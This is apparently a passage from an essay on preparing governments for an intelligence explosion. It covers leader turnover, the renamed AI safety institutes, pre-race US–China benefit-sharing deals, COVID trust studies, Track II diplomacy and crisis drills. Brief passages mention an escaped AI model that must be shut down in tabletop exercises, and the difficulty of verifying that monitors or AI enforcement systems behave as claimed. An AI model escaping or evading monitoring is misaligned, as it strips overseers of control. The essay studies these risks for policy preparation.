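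The formula leaves out the resources each asset requires, and a friendship between officials may take far more of their time than a paper does. It also uses a steady rate of decay, although some assets lose their value when a particular change happens. Researchers, for example, lose leverage over AI companies when AI takes over their work.

Having several contacts helps only if they don't all leave together. If each of three contacts has a 41% chance of remaining after four years, and they leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. If the same minister appointed all three, one election could remove them all, and the chance would be close to 41% again. Anyone who wants a lasting relationship with another government should therefore also get to know its opposition and the civil servants who keep their jobs when ministers change.

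### When leaders change

Nobody has measured the 20%, but political scientists have studied whether commitments between states survive changes of leader. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. It separated ordinary successions from those in which the new leader depended on different groups at home, as when a party backed by business replaces one backed by trade unions. The second kind of succession made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but made no difference in democracies.

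Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were also steadier than other states in their United Nations votes and use of sanctions. But trade policy tended to change in both democracies and non-democracies when a leader with different supporters took office. AI policy may resemble trade policy more than alliance policy, since it also creates winners and losers among domestic industries.

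These findings suggest that an agreement with China is most at risk when Xi Jinping's successor takes over, which could happen soon or many years from now. They are less reassuring about the United States than they look, because formal alliances are between states that are already friends, while an AI agreement would be between rivals and might never go to the Senate. President Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it less than three years later. The AI incident channel has no firmer legal basis than that agreement had.

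Democracies may also keep their promises partly because they avoid making difficult ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking an agreement, so they design their alliances carefully. If so, the good record of democracies is weak evidence that a democracy would keep a promise as demanding as a joint halt to AI development.

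A change of leader can help cooperation between states as well as harm it. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models two states that repeatedly choose how far to cooperate and sometimes misread each other. A state that catches a foreign leader cheating refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves office. This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader, if they can do so without too much sacrifice, and gives leaders who are easy to remove a reason not to cheat. A breach doesn't ruin relations forever, because the other state doesn't hold it against the next leader.

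But a clean record also means that the old leader's good behaviour no longer counts for much. In the earlier arithmetic, two good acts raised the odds that a rival was trustworthy from 1:4 to even. If a new leader sends the odds back to 1:4, the two governments have to repeat the whole process, and they may begin badly. Binghamton University describes research on a "turnover trap", in which new leaders and their rivals probe each other and bluster, citing the 2017 exchanges between Trump and Kim Jong-Un as an example. An intelligence explosion that began in a new leader's first year would come at an especially bad time, before the two governments had rebuilt trust.

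### What happened to the AI safety institutes

Institutions are supposed to keep a relationship going when the people in it leave. The AI safety institutes are a recent test of this. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, to examine advanced models for dangerous abilities. A year later they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The United States was its first chair, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. China did not join, so this was a test among governments that mostly got on well.

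All three bodies had dropped "safety" from their names within thirteen months. Britain's was the first, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change", although in the same announcement the government gave it a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

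The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also help protect American companies from foreign rules the administration considered burdensome. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the institute's core mission as continuing under another name, while Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) calls the renaming more than cosmetic. Both descriptions are fair, since most of the tests stayed but the reason for doing them changed.

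The centre then had three heads in about four months, each of whom British officials would have had to get to know. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director lasted only days in April 2026 and his replacement a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since then. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and former officials say that the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has also been renamed for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, describes the government-wide change of vocabulary behind the new name.

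The British institute has been much steadier. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and its budget is about eight times that of the American centre. In September Andy Burnham's government gave it a new vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China.

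The network also survived, but its work changed. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. All ten members, including the United States, were still listed in 2026. That year they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers matters such as how to choose tests and make the results comparable.

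This turn to measurement probably helped keep the United States in the network, because a government that dislikes regulation can still want accurate tests. It also made the network less useful in a crisis. Comparable test results would help ten governments agree that a model was dangerous, but the guidance does not commit any of them to act. They are also still debating how much evaluators should reveal, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as unsettled in February 2026 because details of a test can help someone misuse a model. If friendly governments need more than a year to settle what to share, American and Chinese officials may need longer to write the rules for their incident channel.

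By the formula, the institutes scored well on survival but lost some of what had made them worth preserving. The lower-level contacts may be in better shape than the turnover of directors suggests, since engineers who have run tests together can keep talking after their institutes are renamed, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Trust and institutions take time to build, which is a reason to start early. Some agreements would also have to come early, even if two governments could negotiate them quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now, before either knows which will win the race to superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources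 to a 20% chance of having everything.

This holds if additional resources matter less to a government the more it already has. Suppose a share x of the resources is worth √x. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The rival, which has an 80% chance of winning, also does better with a guaranteed 80%, which is worth about 0.89, than with the gamble, which is worth 0.8.

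The gains shrink as the winner becomes clearer. If each side's share in the deal equals its chance of winning, they are:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain to stronger side | Gain to weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Two sides can insure each other against losing only while the outcome is uncertain. Once one side is 95% sure of winning, it has little reason to sign anything, however good the terms an AI advisor finds.

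Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Each power controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of ending up with either 10,000 or 1. If a power values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split everything equally would give it 5,000.

The argument holds only if both governments are cautious in this way. If a government values every additional share of the future equally, a sure 20% is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of everything, so it gains nothing from a deal. The two sides must also have compatible beliefs about who is ahead. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand a share x for which √x is at least 0.75, or about 56% of the future. Those demands add up to about 112%, so no deal can satisfy both.

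An AI advisor could correct that kind of overconfidence, which would make a deal easier. But a deal may also be the only part of social preparation that better analysis could destroy. A very accurate forecaster might tell both governments that one of them is 99% certain to win, and the deal would then be worth almost nothing to the likely winner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once some people realise that AI could give them that control, they will have a reason to resist limits on it. In *Idea* (2026), MacAskill proposes an international convention where countries that verifiably pause AI development would draft treaties on subjects such as newly accessible resources and the protection of democracy. The convention would have to meet before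 differences in national power became irreversible. Governments would also have to pause first, so the convention depends on the trust and verification that the rest of social preparation is meant to supply.

### Holding the winner to its word

Suppose the United States and China agree to an even split, and then one wins the race. If the winner keeps its promise, it gets half of everything, which it values at 0.71, but it could break the promise and take everything, which it values at 1. Before the race, the deal insured each country against losing, but the winner now knows it did not need the insurance. The loser may be too weak to punish a breach, and a country that no longer depends on anyone else will not worry about a bad reputation.

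The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a milder example of this problem. It limited each superpower's defences against nuclear missiles, so that both would remain vulnerable and neither would dare to attack. In 2002, with the Soviet Union gone and Russia much weaker, the United States withdrew after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. This broke no promise, but the agreement did not last long after the two sides stopped being equals.

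One remedy is to prevent anyone from winning suddenly. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the two powers grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other gets ahead. The game of trust shows when this could work. An untrustworthy government got 2 when both sides cooperated, 3 when it cheated a cooperative rival, and 1 when both cheated. If the two sides play every year and a cheated rival never cooperates again, cheating gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Let δ be how much the government values next year's payoff compared with this year's. It will keep the agreement if

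δ + δ² + δ³ + … ≥ 1,

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. So even an untrustworthy government will cooperate if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. But if cheating once leaves the rival unable to retaliate, the cheat gets 3 every year instead of 2, and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Nuclear arms treaties could rely on satellites and inspectors because a missile force takes years to build and is hard to hide. A country might be able to develop a decisive AI system secretly in much less time.

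A second possibility is to make shorter agreements and renegotiate them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign while nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. An AI treaty could cover only the next 20 years. But if one side was ahead when the treaty ran out, it would demand better terms, and both sides would race to be ahead by then.

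Governments might also use AI to enforce an agreement. Each could install an AI system that would damage its own side's assets if that side broke the agreement, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter both. Each side would still have to check that the system would really do this, which is the same problem as the hidden password in a monitor, but with higher stakes. The Forethought essay expresses more hope than doubt that some combination of methods would work, but notes that leaders might find them too strange to use.

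The timing of these enforcement systems looks like a bigger problem than their strangeness. The two governments have to make the deal before anyone knows who will win, but the systems need very capable AI, and by the time it exists one side may be clearly ahead. The governments could sign first and build the systems later, but the leader would then have good reason to delay building them.

A smaller promise would be easier to keep. Suppose the winner has to give the loser only a tenth of everything. The loser's share is worth √0.1, or 0.32, compared with 0 without a deal. The winner's nine-tenths are worth 0.95, so it would gain only 0.05 by cheating, compared with 0.29 under an even split. If the two sides start with equal chances of winning, this deal still gives each an expected gain of 0.13, compared with 0.21 from an even split. A modest penalty, such as lost trade or the anger of the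 winner's own voters, might be enough to enforce it.

Small promises also limit the damage if people sign before they understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold theirs for very little to a few insiders. The essay suggests capping what anyone can commit early, and letting a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time. Letting a model cancel deals between governments would be risky, because the winning government would be quick to claim that the deal had been unwise so that it could get out of it.

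### What outlives its founders

Some agreements do last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the most recent major treaty on outer space has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. It helped that for most of that time nobody could have profited much by breaking it. The Moscow–Washington hotline had no such advantage, yet it stayed in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its hourly tests taught each new operator the job, and it never depended on a personal relationship between two people.

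A good handover can do something similar for a personal relationship. Suppose that 20% of contacts still leave each year, but three out of four of those who leave introduce a successor who takes over the relationship. Only 5% of relationships then end each year, and the chance of lasting four years rises from 41% to 81%. The relationship's value in the earlier comparison doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29.

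However, whatever a successor can learn from a file is also what an AI advisor could most easily reconstruct. If turning a friendship into a routine cut its irreplaceable share from 0.7 to 0.35, its value would fall back to 0.14. Introductions are therefore worth more than files. When a departing official tells her counterpart that he can trust her successor as he trusted her, she lends the successor her own reputation, which she can do only while she still has the job.

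A law can protect allies' access to test results. If Congress required the American centre to publish its results, a president who wanted to keep them private would have to change the law or openly ignore it, and allies would notice either one. But the administration could still leave the centre without a director or cut its staff, and the centre would then stop producing the reports that British officials had a legal right to read.

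Unofficial groups can sometimes continue when governments lose interest. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued after Geneva without a treaty or legal powers, and its members could stay on when they left government or their party lost an election. Such groups are therefore well suited to maintaining relationships that officials may want later, but their members would have to keep recruiting people who know whoever is in power.

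## How anyone could tell that social preparation is working

A foundation that funds an unofficial dialogue has to decide every few years whether to renew the grant, even though the crisis the dialogue prepares for hasn't happened. Dickens raised the no-feedback objection against research, but it applies to social preparation too. A diplomat could spend ten years getting to know her counterparts and learn only when a crisis begins that none of them will take her calls.

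People who build trust, coalitions and public consent to prepare for a crisis get some evidence of whether the preparation is working before the crisis comes. Part of that evidence is a record of what they themselves have done. Intermediate results are better evidence because they depend on how other people respond. The most important evidence is performance in the crisis itself, which comes too late to help them prepare for it.

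| | Activity | Intermediate result | Performance in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted channel | Officials meet | The other side answers a test call | The other side believes a real warning |
| Coalition | Organisers collect signatures | Members win a vote or a concession | Members act together when it hurts them |
| Public consent | Campaigners hold town-hall meetings | Support lasts through a year of bad news | Voters accept the drawbacks of a halt |

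The number of meetings held is weak evidence that social preparation is working, because two governments with no intention of cooperating can still hold twenty of them. It is better evidence if the other side answers a call or keeps a promise, since the organisers can't control that. Social preparation has an advantage here over philosophical work on the moral status of AI systems, which produces hardly any evidence of this kind. But these intermediate results are of little use if they don't predict what happens in a crisis. COVID-19 allowed researchers to check whether such results were predictive for a different kind of preparation, in nearly every country at once.

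### Trust and preparedness in the pandemic

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic and ranked the United States first. More than 100 countries had also completed the World Health Organization's own voluntary reviews. These scores covered things like laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021. They estimated the number of infections per person, including unrecorded infections, and the share of infected people who died. They adjusted both figures for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as altitude, national income and the age of the population. They tested whether each of 28 indicators predicted the adjusted figures,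 including the preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and survey answers about trust.

The preparedness scores predicted neither infections nor the death rate among infected people. But infections were lower in countries where more people trusted the government, and the link was stronger for trust in other people, which surveys measured by asking whether most people can be trusted. Denmark stood at about the 75th percentile on both measures. If the links are causal, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every less trusting country might have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the estimate was 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Neither kind of trust predicted the death rate among infected people. This makes sense if trust affects whether people follow public health advice but has little effect on how well hospitals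 treat patients.

The study supports social preparation less strongly than it seems to. Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole countries and did not design the study to find causes. They also tested each indicator separately, although people tend to trust one another less in countries with more corruption and inequality. Some of the 40.3% may therefore be due to honest government rather than trust. Inequality alone did not significantly predict infections, which is slight evidence against the idea that trust is only a proxy for inequality. The two percentages can't be added, because many of the same countries have both kinds of trust.

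Another problem is that the surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled the pandemic. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, mentions research in which people trusted their governments' COVID policies less where more people had died. He therefore looked for measures of trust from before the pandemic, in a smaller group of mostly rich countries. Trust in government by itself accounted for about 22% of the variation in deaths across 35 countries up to mid-November 2020. Initial trust mattered less as the pandemic went on, which suggests that public trust built up once may be less useful years later.

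*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids the timing problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and also finds that higher trust went with fewer deaths. Other studies disagree about which kind of trust helps. Casey describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in science helped by far the most and trust in other people made things worse, perhaps because people who trusted their neighbours took fewer precautions around them. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between trust in science and infections.

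Researchers also disagree about the preparedness scores. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52, so someone who judged the index after the first wave would have concluded that preparation was harmful. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, with better-prepared countries having fewer deaths per person.

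*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* argues that well-prepared countries looked bad partly because they counted more of their cases. With a correction for this, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate at 100 days after the first reported case, and a 9.1% lower rate at 300 days. Bollyky and colleagues had also tried to correct for uncounted cases, but with a different model and over a longer period, so the disagreement is about more than whether to make the correction.

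Even a pandemic that reached almost every country hasn't settled which preparations worked. A crisis line between two governments will provide far less evidence, since there may be only one serious call. Even a good outcome may be hard to interpret. For example, General Li took General Milley's calls, but he might have taken them even if the two hadn't known each other.

### Building trust on purpose

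Even if trust saved lives in the pandemic, Denmark's took generations to develop, and a government can't create that much in a year. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) provides much better evidence that people can build confidence deliberately, because it reports an experiment whose results were then tested in a crisis.

The experiment involved 254 government clinics in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose some for community monitoring, in which patients and staff met to discuss a scorecard on the clinic, agreed on improvements, and met again after one, three and nine months. Other clinics competed for a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The rest carried on as before. The researchers finished their follow-up survey in June 2013, eleven months before Ebola reached the country.

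In that survey, people near the treated clinics were 7% more likely to use a government clinic. Their satisfaction had risen by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A funder might reasonably have called this a small success. But during the epidemic, areas with treated clinics reported 62% more suspected Ebola cases. The share of those cases that tested positive was about the same as elsewhere, so people were probably reporting more readily rather than catching Ebola more often. About one in seven patients who reported in the treated areas died, compared with one in four in the others.

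In this case, an intermediate result did come before better performance in a crisis, although its size was a poor guide to the size of the later improvement. Choosing the clinics at random also addresses the main criticism of the pandemic studies, because treated areas could have started out less corrupt or more equal only by chance.

Deaths of children under five fell by 38% in the areas with community monitoring, so patients may have trusted those clinics because the care had improved. That would support building trust through useful work, but it would offer less support for building it through social events. A later study of community monitoring in Uganda found weak effects, possibly because child deaths there had already fallen considerably. Villagers deciding whether to visit a nurse are also in a very different position from a government deciding whether a rival is lying.

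Some evidence also suggests that trust-building doesn't have to start early. Bollyky and colleagues note that governments and aid workers rebuilt trust during West Africa's Ebola epidemic, which lasted about two years. They did this partly by training youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on households every day. People in an intelligence explosion might have less time, but the example shows that late trust-building can work when respected local people are available to help.

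### What evaluations of Track II have found

Evaluators of unofficial diplomacy have much less evidence. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews the research for the United States Institute of Peace, which has funded many dialogues. It covers mainly conflicts between groups with opposed identities, and finds that participants usually came away with more empathy and trust. Some studies found that these changes faded or reversed after people went home, especially if the conflict continued. Few researchers have tested the effects with randomised experiments. According to the review, nobody knows how dialogue builds trust, or whether trust contributes more than empathy to political change.

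A participant's new attitude or idea can influence a crisis only if it reaches somebody in power. Specialists call this "transfer", and most of the evidence for it comes from single cases. People close to the leadership may be less willing to question official policy, though organisers often assume they are the best people to invite. Transfer can also fail because it happens on only one side. If the Israeli participants in a dialogue persuade their government but the Palestinian participants don't persuade theirs, the official negotiators will be no closer to agreement.

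The most famous success is the Oslo process, which began with unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people linked to the Palestine Liberation Organization and led to an official accord in 1993. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, counted 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004. More than half took place between the accord and the start of the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The number of projects would therefore have been a misleading measure of progress, because it was highest shortly before the peace process collapsed. Çuhadar and Dayton also found that organisers shared unvalidated beliefs about how their ideas reached politicians, and did little planning to get them there.

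Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, interviewed 31 people involved in talks about the wars in Yemen and Syria. They had mostly failed to influence the official negotiations, largely because those had stalled. When asked for examples of success, they often gave vague answers. One explained that an idea goes through "so many iterations" that nobody could show it had come from an unofficial meeting. Another pointed out that the organisers aren't in the room when the governments negotiate.

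Suppose a retired general suggests at a private meeting that two navies exchange their duty officers' telephone numbers. A professor repeats the suggestion to a minister's adviser, who has already heard something similar from an admiral. A year later, the minister announces the exchange as his own idea. The general may have caused it, made it slightly more likely, or had no influence. An evaluator could interview everyone involved, but the adviser has promised confidentiality and the minister wants the credit. In a civil war, publishing the chain of conversations could also endanger participants, as one of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees warned.

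Some organisations count how often officials mention their work. The United Nations envoy for Syria, for example, mentioned a women's advisory board in all his statements to the Security Council in 2021. Counting mentions is better than counting meetings, because the envoy chose to mention the board. But mentioning a board is an easy way to look inclusive, and an envoy can do it without taking any of the board's advice.

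Organisers and funders also have reasons to report success. An organiser who says that five years of meetings achieved nothing may lose her next grant, and the official who funded the meetings may look foolish. This makes the more pessimistic evaluations easier to believe. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned Paffenholz and Hashem's report and had helped to set up one of the advisory groups it discusses. The agency had little to gain from a finding that most of the work had not reached the negotiators.

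Vague goals make it too easy to find success. *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, a guide for funders, lists several ways such dialogues might help, including exchanging information, training experts, keeping contact alive through political change and providing a channel in a crisis. It doesn't claim to prove that the dialogues are effective. All of these benefits are plausible, but a funder who accepts any of them afterwards as success will usually find one. If a useless dialogue has a 20% chance of appearing to succeed on each of seven goals, and the chances are independent, it will appear to succeed on at least one 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). Organisers should therefore say beforehand which result they expect and by when. It would also help to name a result that would persuade them to stop.

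### Calling without warning

Two governments can test whether they can reach each other before a crisis happens. They could agree that either may call the other at any time during the next three months, using a code word that identifies the call as a drill. Each would record how long it took to reach a duty officer, and then someone allowed to make decisions. The drill could reveal a translator's mistake or an out-of-date telephone number before it did any harm.

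Drills test staff and equipment much better than they test leaders. Suppose the hotline works 90% of the time, and that in a serious quarrel there is a 40% chance that the other government will refuse to talk. A call then has a 54% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.6). If regular drills make the hotline work 99% of the time, the chance rises only to 59%. A drill held while relations were good would not have revealed that the Chinese defence ministry would refuse to talk in 2023.

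A hotline between governments can close quickly. North and South Korea restored their hotlines in July 2021, after North Korea had stopped using them the year before, and began making routine daily calls. Two weeks later, North Korea stopped answering in protest at a joint American and South Korean military exercise. South Korea could not have predicted this from the calls, but it did at least find out before it needed the line in an emergency.

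The most useful drills would happen when relations are bad. If two governments chose the dates at random, some test calls would fall in the same week as a new trade restriction or a spying scandal. A government's answer in such a week would be better evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. The American and Chinese governments could do this with their AI incident channel once they have decided who staffs it.

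### Rehearsing a crisis

A crisis exercise can test what people do with a message, as well as the line of communication that a drill tests. RAND, an American research organisation, has run several series of exercises about AI. In the American series, according to RAND, participants play the president's most senior security advisers, who meet to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by an AI system, causing a pandemic.

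*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. The main purpose was to give them practical experience of the problems that advanced AI might cause, rather than to measure how well prepared they were.

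*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These are opinions about what a government needs, from people who had just spent hours imagining that they needed it. The participants' desire for a plan also fits poorly with the view that relationships matter much more than analysis.

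Organisers could measure performance more directly by timing how long a group takes to contact the company whose model has escaped, and checking whether it calls someone with the power to shut the model down. They could then repeat the exercise a year later with a new scenario. If half the groups had worked with the company's staff in the meantime, the difference in performance between the two halves would give some idea of how much those relationships helped. With only ten groups the estimate would be rough, since one unusually good chairperson could account for much of the difference.

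Most exercises also leave out the rival government, so when American officials play their own government, someone else has to invent Beijing's response. A joint exercise with Chinese officials would be more realistic, but each government would worry about revealing its real plans. Companies and governments have found it easier to practise together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information about threats. The American agency running it did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders could not judge how hard the test was.

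At least one exercise gave an accurate warning. In Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, American officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic that began in China. They found that federal agencies were confused about who was in charge and that states had trouble getting supplies. Officials did not fix these problems in time, and both returned with COVID-19 a few months later. The exercise was a better guide to American performance than the country's first place in the preparedness index.

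### Small promises and repeated surveys

Two governments can also test each other with minor agreements, but a kept promise is weak evidence of trustworthiness if an untrustworthy government would probably have kept it too. For example, they might promise to report every publicly known AI incident within 48 hours, which either could check by reading the news. If a trustworthy government would keep such a promise 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90%, ten kept promises would multiply the odds that a government is trustworthy by only about 1.7 (the tenth power of 0.95/0.9), even if each were independent evidence. A single difficult step that a trustworthy government is twice as likely to take would double those odds.

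A broken promise would be more informative than a kept one, since it would halve the odds of good faith (0.05/0.1). Small agreements are therefore better at revealing trouble than at proving good faith. Governments that want stronger evidence could start reporting less public incidents, as in Chan's "selective sharing", but compliance would then be harder to observe, because nobody else could tell when a report was missing.

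The most useful test of public consent would be to interview the same panel of people repeatedly, because separate polls can't distinguish lasting support from passing opinion. If two separate polls, a year apart, each find 60% support for an emergency halt, the same 60% of the public may have supported it both times. Or as few as 20% may have done so (60 + 60 − 100), with everyone else changing their minds.

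A panel can also test whether support survives bad news. Researchers could ask 2,000 people about a 90-day halt, then tell a randomly chosen half that it would delay a promising cancer drug and that another country might cheat. Suppose support falls from 60% to 48% in that half and stays at 60% in the other. If it recovers to 57% three months later, most of the drop was temporary. If it is still 48%, the original 60% depended on people not having heard the objections, and campaigners still have time to change the proposal.

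Even a good panel result might not predict support during a real halt. People who answer questions about a policy every three months think about it more than their neighbours, and reading about a delayed drug is much easier than waiting for one. Casey's finding that earlier trust mattered less as the pandemic continued suggests that support would need checking during a halt as well as before it.

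### Feedback on analysis

Much intellectual analysis makes predictions that events can confirm or refute, so it would be unfair to compare the best-tested kinds of social preparation with only the most abstract kinds of research. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An analyst who makes fifty such forecasts a year will learn whether her judgement is any good sooner than a diplomat who is waiting for one crisis.

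Analysts who don't give numbers can also check their views against events. MacCarthy and Schonander advised modest US–China talks, and within three months the September agreement showed that they had been right not to expect red lines yet, and perhaps too cautious about the rest.

Whether decision-makers use an idea is another source of feedback, but it has the same weaknesses for a policy paper as for a private dialogue. A minister may adopt an idea because it suits her politics, or cite a paper to support a decision she had already made. A published idea is easier to trace than one exchanged in confidence, since the paper has a date and an official may have copied its wording. Even so, adoption is evidence only that the idea was persuasive or convenient, and a bad plan can be adopted for the same reasons.

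Researchers can also test a plan in the same exercises that test relationships. They could give it to half the groups and see whether those groups respond faster or overlook fewer problems. This would not work for questions such as whether an AI system can suffer, because researchers have no known answer to check a group's answer against. Social preparation is therefore clearly easier to test than the philosophical research Dickens had in mind, but its advantage over practical policy design is much smaller.

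Some of that smaller advantage comes from drills testing the crisis response directly. The duty officer who answers a drill may be the same person who answers in the crisis, using the same telephone. A forecaster who is good at predicting trade talks has shown skill at a related task, but her plan for an intelligence explosion could still be wrong. But forecasts cost little to produce and anyone can check them, while governments usually keep drill results secret. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant might find the forecaster easier to judge, even if the duty officer's test was better.
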